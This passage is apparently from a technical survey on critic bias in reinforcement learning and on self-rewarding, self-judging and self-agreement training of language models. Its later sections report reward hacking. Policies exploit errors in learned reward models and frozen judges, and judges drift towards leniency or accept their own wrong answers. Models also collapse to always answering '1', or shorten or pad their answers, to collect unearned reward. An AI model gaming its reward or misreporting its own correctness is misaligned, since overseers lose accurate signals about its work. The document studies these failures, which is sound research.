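REDQ's critics start from different random parameters, but they learn from the same experience and targets. If all ten overrate an unfamiliar action by 5 points, the lower of any two estimates is still 5 points too high. Adding critics helps when their errors differ, but only new evidence can correct an error they all share.

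### When no new experience arrives

Offline reinforcement learning removes this source of evidence, because the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and cannot try actions itself. Suppose the records contain throttle settings between 0 and 0.5, and returns rise steadily from 0 to 5 over that range. A critic that extends the line will predict a return of 10 for full throttle, when the true result is a crash with a return of −20. An online learner would discover this the first time it tried full throttle. Offline, the policy moves to full throttle, the critic uses its own prediction of 10 in its targets, and the data contain no full-throttle result to correct the error.

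Fujimoto, Meger and Doina Precup called this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the policy to actions like those in the data. For finite problems in which an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, they proved that a fully constrained policy has no extrapolation error and that the method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data. In the example, the constrained policy would choose a throttle of 0.5.

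*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several offline methods on Atari games, using data from a single partly trained player. The existing algorithms did worse than both an ordinary DQN that learned by playing the games and the player that supplied their data. A version of BCQ for games beat the other offline methods. The strongest methods also had the most stable value estimates, which supports the view that extrapolation error was the main cause of failure.

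Aviral Kumar and colleagues left the policy free and changed the critic instead. Their *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), known as CQL, adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss:

α[average Q for the policy's actions − average Q for the recorded actions]

Training reduces this difference by lowering estimates for actions that the policy favours and raising them for actions in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, explains that recorded rewards hold the estimates for familiar actions in place, so the penalty mostly lowers those for unfamiliar ones. With a suitable α, the critic's value for the policy is no higher than the true value. In the throttle example, a large enough penalty would bring the false estimate of 10 below 5.

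This kind of pessimism penalises unfamiliar actions whether they are dangerous or good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random behaviour for two simulated robots, and its performance fell as the share of random data rose. The gap between CQL's estimate and the true value grows as the policy moves away from the behaviour in the data. If most of the data is random, an expert policy differs greatly from that behaviour, so CQL penalises what it should learn.

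### Critic bias in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly aim to lower value estimates only where the critic seems unreliable. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives limits on overestimation from the uncertainty in the critic's targets, assuming that very large errors are rare. It concludes that lowering each target according to its variance is enough to control the bias.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the overestimation to the usual squared-error loss. Under that loss, a target 10 points from the critic's estimate produces a gradient ten times as large as a target 1 point away, so the noisiest targets have the most influence. The method gives uncertain targets less weight and uses a loss whose gradient stops growing beyond a certain distance.

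Both methods need the critic's uncertainty to show up as variance, so neither can be expected to catch an error that is the same every time.

*Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) also addresses underestimation. It combines pessimistic estimates with two policies that explore optimistically, which gives the agent more chances to try underrated actions and correct their estimates.

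A small experiment in *CARE-VI* (2026) tests separately whether a better evaluator makes the targets more accurate and whether it improves the choice of actions. The two estimates used to select actions overrated those near 0.55, one by 0.45 and the other by 0.225. A third estimate, used only for evaluation, overrated actions near −0.55 by 0.12. When the selecting estimates also evaluated the chosen action, bias built up in the targets. Evaluating with the third estimate instead kept the bias near zero, but the chosen actions were still about as far from the best one. They improved only when the method also lowered the scores of actions on which the selecting estimates disagreed.

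So an independent evaluator can stop inflated credit from spreading without correcting the choice that caused it. But the experiment guaranteed independence by placing the errors in different regions, and critics that learn from the same experience may not be independent.

### Training language models without a critic

Some training methods for language models avoid a critic's errors by having no critic. PPO, the policy-gradient method that Chang and colleagues compared with their auction, normally uses one. Its critic estimates V(s), the value of the text so far, and training compares the outcome with that estimate, whereas TD3 moves the policy up the slope of Q.

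Using the estimate purely as a baseline, a number subtracted from the final reward, adds no bias even if the estimate is wrong. The baseline b depends only on the state, and the probabilities of all the actions sum to 1, so its average effect on the gradient is

b × Σ∇π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0

A wrong baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. Bootstrapping can introduce bias because it replaces part of the actual return with the critic's later estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias, since bootstrapping makes the updates steadier but passes on the critic's mistakes.

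GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the critic by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing their rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

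Training without a critic saves memory and computing time, since the critic is often about as large as the model being trained. It also removes bootstrapping, so an overestimate late in an answer can't inflate the credit of earlier tokens. The policy can't influence a learned value through the situations it visits, because there is no learned value.

GRPO's main drawback is that it gives every token in an answer the same credit, while a good critic could identify the step where the answer went wrong. GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. A critic could still give some credit for partial progress on such problems, if its estimates were accurate enough.

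Training without a critic still depends on the reward source, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in a learned reward model. Comparing answers within a group cancels an error only if it affects them all equally. If a reward model gives every answer an extra point, the group's mean rises by one point and the credits stay the same. An extra point for only the long answers would raise their credit.

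## Language models that judge their own answers

GRPO needs a reward for every answer, and in self-rewarding training the model supplies it by grading its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this to get past two limits of the usual approach. Human preference data is only as good as human judgement, and a reward model trained on it stays frozen while the policy improves. If one model both answers and grades, training might improve both skills, since grading is also an instruction-following task.

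### How the model trains on its own grades

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and two small sets of human data. One held 3,200 highly rated answers to instructions. The other held 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with people's rankings of the same answers. Training on both produced the first model, M1. Each later round had five steps:

1. A separate, unchanging model wrote new prompts.
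2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded every answer out of 5, three times, and the average became the answer's score. The grading prompt gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. Training on these pairs produced the next model, which did the writing and grading in the next round.

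The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π₀ is a fixed reference copy of the model and β is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

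The grades are used only to choose the pairs. As with GRPO, adding a point to every answer's grade therefore changes nothing until grades reach the maximum of 5 and begin to tie. No gradient passes through the grades, but the policy and the judge share all their weights, so each round of training also changes the judge that assigns credit in the next round.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
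|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged which answers won. M3 scored above Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, an impressive result in early 2024 for a model trained on so little human data. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and each later model beat a baseline by a wider margin.

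However, most of the judge's improvement came from human grading examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent. Two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 points. The answers also became 2.3 times as long, and because judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, length may explain some of the higher win rate. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3 per cent for M1 to 57.7 for M3. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the method's weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps.

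Claude 2, a model from a different company, also provided some supervision during training by comparing answers from successive saved versions of the model to help decide when to stop each round. This could have limited the damage from a bad set of grades, but the experiment did not include a run without Claude 2.

A model can score its own answers too highly because it misses its own mistakes, because it favours text that resembles its own, or because training has changed its standards.

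### Wrong answers that look right

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a model can catch its own mistakes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had to answer in a format that suppressed reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It judged its answers without seeing the correct ones and was then trained to produce answers like those it had accepted. On average over three runs, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

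If a is the policy's accuracy, and the judge accepts a fraction T of right answers and F of wrong ones, the total acceptance rate is

p = aT + (1 − a)F

Before training, the acceptance rate p was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Training raised F, the rate at which the model accepted its wrong answers, to about 0.91 and left accuracy a almost unchanged. Since p can't exceed 1, the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed 1 − a, so it must be small for a policy that is usually right. When the model could reason step by step on similar problems, it started at 84 per cent accuracy, and the gap was 9 points instead of 74.

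In Zhou's controls, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 per cent of those from after one round, so the inflation didn't depend on changes in the judge. Models from other families, which had no text of their own to favour, also accepted more wrong answers. Llama's rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent, and Gemma's from 76 to 92. When training rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 points.

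The increase was 26 points for Qwen's own judgement but only 9 for Llama's, so part of the inflation was probably specific to the Qwen judge. The rest was common to all three families, and a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. As with critics that learn from the same experience, adding judges helps little when they make the same errors.

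When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit to its own answer before using the candidate answer cut this to 1.2 per cent. With this version of the judge as the training reward, false acceptances stayed at zero.

The reason is that an independent judge that requires an exact match with its own answer can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptances can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent here. The same model could solve most of the problems probably because the set-up suppressed reasoning only in the policy. On problems that the model can't solve even with reasoning, the limit offers much less protection, and a policy and judge with the same weights may well make the same mistake. The comparison also requires answers short enough to match exactly, as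 do rewards based on a majority vote among a model's own answers.

### Favouring one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested for a narrower fault, self-preference. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each to compare its own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by the other two models. All three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time.

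Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries, and the relationship was roughly linear. They treated the correlation as evidence that recognition causes preference, but not as proof. The judgements were also noisy, since Llama 2 reversed 89 per cent of its choices when the two summaries swapped places.

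A model may prefer its own summary because the summary is better, so later studies added a separate measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three outside models as reference judges for tasks without checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers. On a set of programming problems, judges that had written the worse program still chose it 40 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

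An overall figure for bias can hide this. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. If the judge votes for its own answer at a rate V when it is better and U when it is worse, then

bias = (1 − a)U − a(1 − V)

With a = 0.8, U = 0.5 and V = 0.9, the bias is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. The judge votes for half of its inferior answers, but this small bias makes it look almost fair.

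Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that U is misleading too. A model that got a problem wrong is often a poor judge of that problem, and might pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. They therefore swapped the judge's inferior answer for another model's inferior answer to the same question, and counted only the difference as self-preference:

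| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across all their tests, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained. It disappeared when they repeated Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiments, though they did not retest the models trained to recognise themselves. Some samples were tiny, such as the 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics. Still, larger models seem to have a real self-preference on some tasks. On the general-knowledge test, the excess in the Qwen2.5 family rose steadily with size, from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 at 72 billion.

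Results for newer models are also mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 favoured its own answers the most, by 1.09 points, and a small Qwen3.6 model favoured its own the least, scoring them 0.90 points lower than other models' answers. The apparent self-preference disappeared after the study controlled for other differences.

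*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven vision-language models grade their own and one another's answers. After subtracting each judge's general leniency and each model's general ability, it found that all eleven favoured themselves, by 2.6 points out of 100 on average. The weakest model favoured itself most, by 12.9 points. This method can't fully separate self-preference from repeated mistakes, because a model that misreads a picture when answering may misread it again when grading.

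In a self-rewarding loop, simple self-preference should mostly cancel out, because all the answers being compared come from the same model. Familiarity could still affect the judgments, though. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to perplexity. A judge that prefers low-perplexity text would favour the most typical of its four answers, and several rounds of training might then make the answers more alike.

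### Training the judge as well as the policy

Yuan and colleagues trained the judge directly only once, on the human examples. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a way to keep training the judge without more human data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the same model compared pairs of its own judgements and chose the more accurate one in each pair. DPO then trained the model on the best and worst judgements as well as the best and worst answers.

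After four rounds of training, the model won 39.4 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length. The figure was 22.9 per cent before training and 35.5 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding under the same controls. The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. It agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4 per cent of 170 fixed pairs of answers, which was above the 53.0 per cent from ordinary self-rewarding but only slightly above the 56.0 per cent before training.

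In the same experiments, the judge drifted toward leniency. Its average score for answers from the original Llama model, which stayed fixed, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, even though the answers were no better.

The comparisons between judgements helped cause this. When two judgements gave different scores, the model chose the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. Each of these choices trained the judge to give high scores, and as more answers received scores close to 5, the judge became less able to tell them apart. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained only the policy.

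They also changed how pairs were formed, to stop the answers from growing longer. Among answers with scores near the top, the shortest became the preferred one, and among those near the bottom, the longest became the rejected one. The cut-offs depend on a setting ρ:

top group: S ≥ (1 − ρ)S_max + ρS_min

bottom group: S ≤ (1 − ρ)S_min + ρS_max

If the scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, every answer that scores 4.2 or above is in the top group. A short answer that scores 4.3 can then beat a long one that scores 5.

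In the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding, turning length control off raised the raw win rate from 35.4 to 36.1 per cent but lowered the length-corrected rate from 35.5 to 34.7. GPT-4, the outside evaluator, evidently also favoured longer answers to some extent. Stronger length control cut the average answer from 2,005 characters to 1,806, and the raw win rate fell to 32.0 per cent while the corrected rate rose slightly to 35.8.

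An outside judge does not always give better results than a model grading itself. The corrected win rate was 24.6 per cent when a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the pairs for the first round, and 27.9 per cent when the 8-billion-parameter model graded itself. The researchers suspected that the larger judge had its own bias towards length.

### Comparing the judge with its previous version

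Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, which they found too weak to grade well from a written prompt. They scored each answer by how much more likely it had become since the start of training:

r = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

When a language model judges its own answers, the feedback loop is unusually direct. Training raises the probability of an answer the model preferred, which raises the score for similar answers in the next round, whether or not they are good.

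CREAM has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five answers. It then calculates C, the average fraction of pairs that both put in the same order, and trains on

C × (DPO loss) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the pair reversed)

The update stops when the model gives the preferred order a probability of C, so doubtful rankings change the model less. If C is 0.9, for example, training stops raising that probability at 90 per cent, whereas ordinary DPO always keeps raising it.

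The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics tests. M1 had trained only on human-written answers.

| Model | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| M2 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| M3 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| M4 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| M5 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| M6 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Wang and colleagues tested whether simpler changes would work as well as CREAM. By M3, a penalty for moving too far from the reference model gave 81.8 per cent, while a hand-picked value of C and averaging the scores of three separately trained models each gave 81.3. CREAM reached 83.4, so gentler training alone does not account for the gain.

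The explanation for CREAM's success may be incomplete. In its first round, C averaged only 0.39, which by the formula should push the model slightly towards the lower-ranked answer, yet accuracy rose. C is also an average over the whole data set, so the method softens every pair equally, whether or not the pair is reliable.

Llama 2, a weaker starting model, gained much less. Ordinary self-rewarding lowered its score from 49.4 per cent to 40.1 by M3, while CREAM raised it to 50.5. An external reward model that used the tasks' correct answers raised it to 59.4.

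Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the error of self-rewarding can shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of samples n grows, and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over successive rounds. They attribute this to the model becoming more internally consistent. But a model can judge answers consistently and still be wrong. By M3, CREAM's model agreed with its predecessor on 92 per cent of rankings, while its accuracy at ranking answers was no higher than about 70 per cent. The collapse of ordinary self-rewarding over six rounds also suggests that the theory's assumptions don't hold for every model.

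A collapse in performance does not by itself show that the judge was at fault. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming with a simple policy gradient. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 25 to 81 per cent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

### Frozen judges and judges that keep up

Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares the policy's answers using a copy of the base model saved before training. An answer's reward on each criterion is the share of the other answers it beats. Training adds the criteria one at a time and puts half of the total weight on the newest one. The policy starts with the same parameters as the judge and diverges from it at the first update.

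The policy can still learn to exploit a frozen judge's mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found no improvement in the true accuracy of policies trained against frozen judges. Calibrating the judge carefully may help. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward from a judge calibrated in advance never exceeded the policy's true accuracy over 25,600 answers per run.

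*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives another argument against frozen judges. Once a policy's answers are too good for the judge to tell apart, the judge's scores can no longer guide improvement. The system has a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. The Challenger and Solver start from the same Qwen3 model but train separately, and the Judge is a reward model built on Llama.

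The Judge keeps training, but never on its own scores. Instead, it learns from two kinds of pair whose order Chu and colleagues assume in advance:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer tasks.
- An answer assembled from separately solved subtasks should beat one that the Solver writes in a single attempt.

J-Zero beat competing methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on tasks without them. It kept improving through ten rounds, while the competing methods declined after two, and it did better with a co-trained Judge than with a frozen one. These results support updating the Judge, but they don't show that it should share weights with the policy. The Judge could also learn something irrelevant from the assumed rankings, such as to reward length if assembled answers are usually longer.

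Sharing weights does not always make the judge worse. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write moral arguments, with the model judging its own arguments as its weights changed. On 6,433 pairs of arguments that it ranked consistently both before and after training, it chose the one people preferred about 82 per cent of the time at both points.

Other systems update the judge on the policy's latest answers but keep part of the evaluation fixed. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that training a judge on the policy's own answers improved results. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training a separate model that writes the grading criteria. A frozen verifier applies the criteria, and part of the reward for the model that writes them comes from answers with a known ranking.

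Co-training can also bring back the free-rider problem seen in the bucket brigade. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a model to write critiques that a policy uses to revise its answers. One version rewards a critique whenever the revised answer is better, so a useless critique can earn credit for an improvement the policy would have made anyway. In another version, the reward also depends on whether the critique identified a real weakness and whether the revision acted on it.

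### Judges that learn from checked answers

A policy and its judge can share weights more safely when an outside check also trains the judge. In *V1* (2026), one model writes several solutions to a problem, and test cases or known answers show which are correct. The same model then compares pairs of these solutions and earns a reward for judging them correctly. Training the model to write solutions can still change how it judges, but it loses reward if it starts accepting wrong ones.

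*SPARK* (2025) also uses one set of weights for answering and judging, and reuses the model's checked answers to train it as a judge. *URPO* (2025) adds preference data to the checkable problems, so the shared model is also trained to judge open-ended answers.

The outside check may cover only some of the judge's verdicts. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a model to criticise each step of its reasoning as it solves a problem. The critique reward depends on whether the model's last verdict, on the final answer, is right. This reward trains the earlier verdicts only indirectly, so the model can approve a faulty step and still get the full reward.

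Mathematical proofs are harder to check than final answers, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for faults in proofs and a generator that learns to find and fix faults in its own proofs before submitting them. The verifier can correctly give a bad proof a low score while citing faults that aren't there, so a second check, called meta-verification, examines its criticisms. This check greatly reduced the number of nonexistent faults the verifier cited.

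Training alternated between the verifier and the generator. As the proofs became harder to grade, the developers put more computing power into verification and used the results as new training labels, without human graders. This let the verifier keep improving on harder proofs, but any mistake the repeated checks missed became part of its own training data.

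## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

In self-rewarding training, a judge reads and grades each answer, though it may share its weights with the policy. Some methods have no judge and instead reward an answer for matching the model's other answers to the same question, or for how confident the model was when writing it. Neither reward needs labels, so researchers can train on any question, including unsolved ones. But the policy produces the whole reward, and nothing outside the model checks it.

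### Majority votes and confidence scores

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a majority vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer, y, serves as the label. Each sampled answer yᵢ then earns

R(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

GRPO trains the model on 32 of these answers. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, without the correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. It fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent on a test of graduate-level science.

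Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded confidence instead. Their method, Intuitor, gives each answer a score called self-certainty:

C = −(1/(n|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| pᵢ(j))

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gave token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives each one 25 per cent scores 0. Probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 0.43, and 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent score 2.08. The score does not depend on whether the favoured token is right.

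A related reward is the negative of the average entropy:

E = −(1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

The entropy H is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly, so this reward also favours certainty.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent when the reward was based on self-certainty, and to 63.6 per cent when it was based on either majority votes or correct answers. On a programming test that the training did not cover, the score rose from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent after training with self-certainty, but was 8.5 per cent after training with correct answers.

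### When 60 per cent of the answers agree

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same answer six times. If each answer earns 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO then gives each of the six a credit of 0.82 and each of the others −1.22, whether the six are right or wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If p is the probability of the majority answer, and each round of training runs until it has the best policy for that round's reward, then p becomes

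p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the round. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. The table compares a question where the majority is right with one where the majority is wrong and the other 40 per cent of answers are right.

| Round | Average reward | Accuracy, majority right | Accuracy, majority wrong |
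|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 99% | 1% |

Real updates go only part of the way towards each round's best policy, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 if every update raises p and the most common answer never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result. In the second case, the reward starts 0.2 above the accuracy and ends almost 1 above it, which is about the largest credit inflation possible on this scale.

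The same arithmetic explains why the method can help so much at first. The right answer only needs to be the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time, training moves accuracy towards 100 per cent.

He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident but its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

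### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for much longer. At its best, the model roughly doubled its original average score on three competition sets it had not trained on. When trained on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 old AIME problems, it roughly matched a model trained on correct answers. But on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached only about three-quarters of the final score of a model trained on correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By update 1,200, the model was responding to every question with incoherent text and the answer 1.

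A model that always answers 1 always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. The 60 per cent example doesn't predict this outcome, because there the model settles on the most common answer to each question separately. One answer can take over everywhere only if training on one question changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a direction in parameter space that many questions share. Removing this direction prevented collapse entirely, and adding it back caused collapse, which is good evidence for the explanation. The theory also ranked training runs by risk, but its predictions were right no more often than those of a rule that always predicted collapse.

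Confidence rewards can fail sooner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, used the same 7,500 MATH problems as Zhao and colleagues and very similar settings. These are their accuracies on MATH-500 when self-certainty was the reward:

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
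| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Eighty updates amount to less than one and a half passes through the problems. Results also depended on the test. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1 to 78.8 per cent on MATH-500 but fell from 50.0 to 30.8 per cent on AIME 2025.

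Much of the early gain came from formatting. At the start, Qwen2.5-3B put 67 of its MATH-500 answers in the wrong format, and 31 of those were correct. After 20 updates only three were in the wrong format. The number of correct, properly formatted answers rose from 260 to 288, but the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. After 40 updates it was down to 261. (The paper gives 235, apparently because it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

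Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second look at the reasoning, became rarer during training. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder of a long polynomial division. Before training it found the right answer, −13x + 3, but went on rechecking until it ran out of space. After 40 updates it gave that answer promptly, but after 80 it promptly gave a wrong one, −5x + 3.

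Other confidence rewards have more specific flaws. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.35, while a hundred such tokens score 0.00003, so the model trained by He and colleagues learned to write very short answers. When the reward instead used entropy averaged over the tokens, the model padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

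### Gains from random rewards

An early gain in accuracy may not show that agreement or confidence carries information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under different rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with correct labels, 27.1 with majority votes, 24.1 with deliberately incorrect labels and 21.4 with random rewards. The gain from random rewards was about four-fifths as large as the gain from majority votes, so the 27.1 points cannot all be credited to agreement.

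Random rewards often had no effect on Llama3 and OLMo2 models, so Zuo and colleagues' result on Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence for majority voting than their larger gains on Qwen. The Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent.

Random rewards help some models, which is puzzling because good and bad answers get the same credit on average, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause is clipping, a standard feature of GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. They argued that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in computer code, which works well for it, and the share of its answers that used code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent.

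Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They found that clipping makes the model more deterministic, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also reported similar gains in the Llama and QwQ families. However, according to their paper, Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and could make reasoning worse, and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

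Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 when given the first 60 per cent of each problem, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8 per cent. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

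Memorised answers may not explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo-2 model and replaced the questions with random tokens. After 500 steps, the results still differed sharply depending on whether the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

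Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the scores reported for models before training. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, which requires no training. This fits the finding that much of Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came from formatting.

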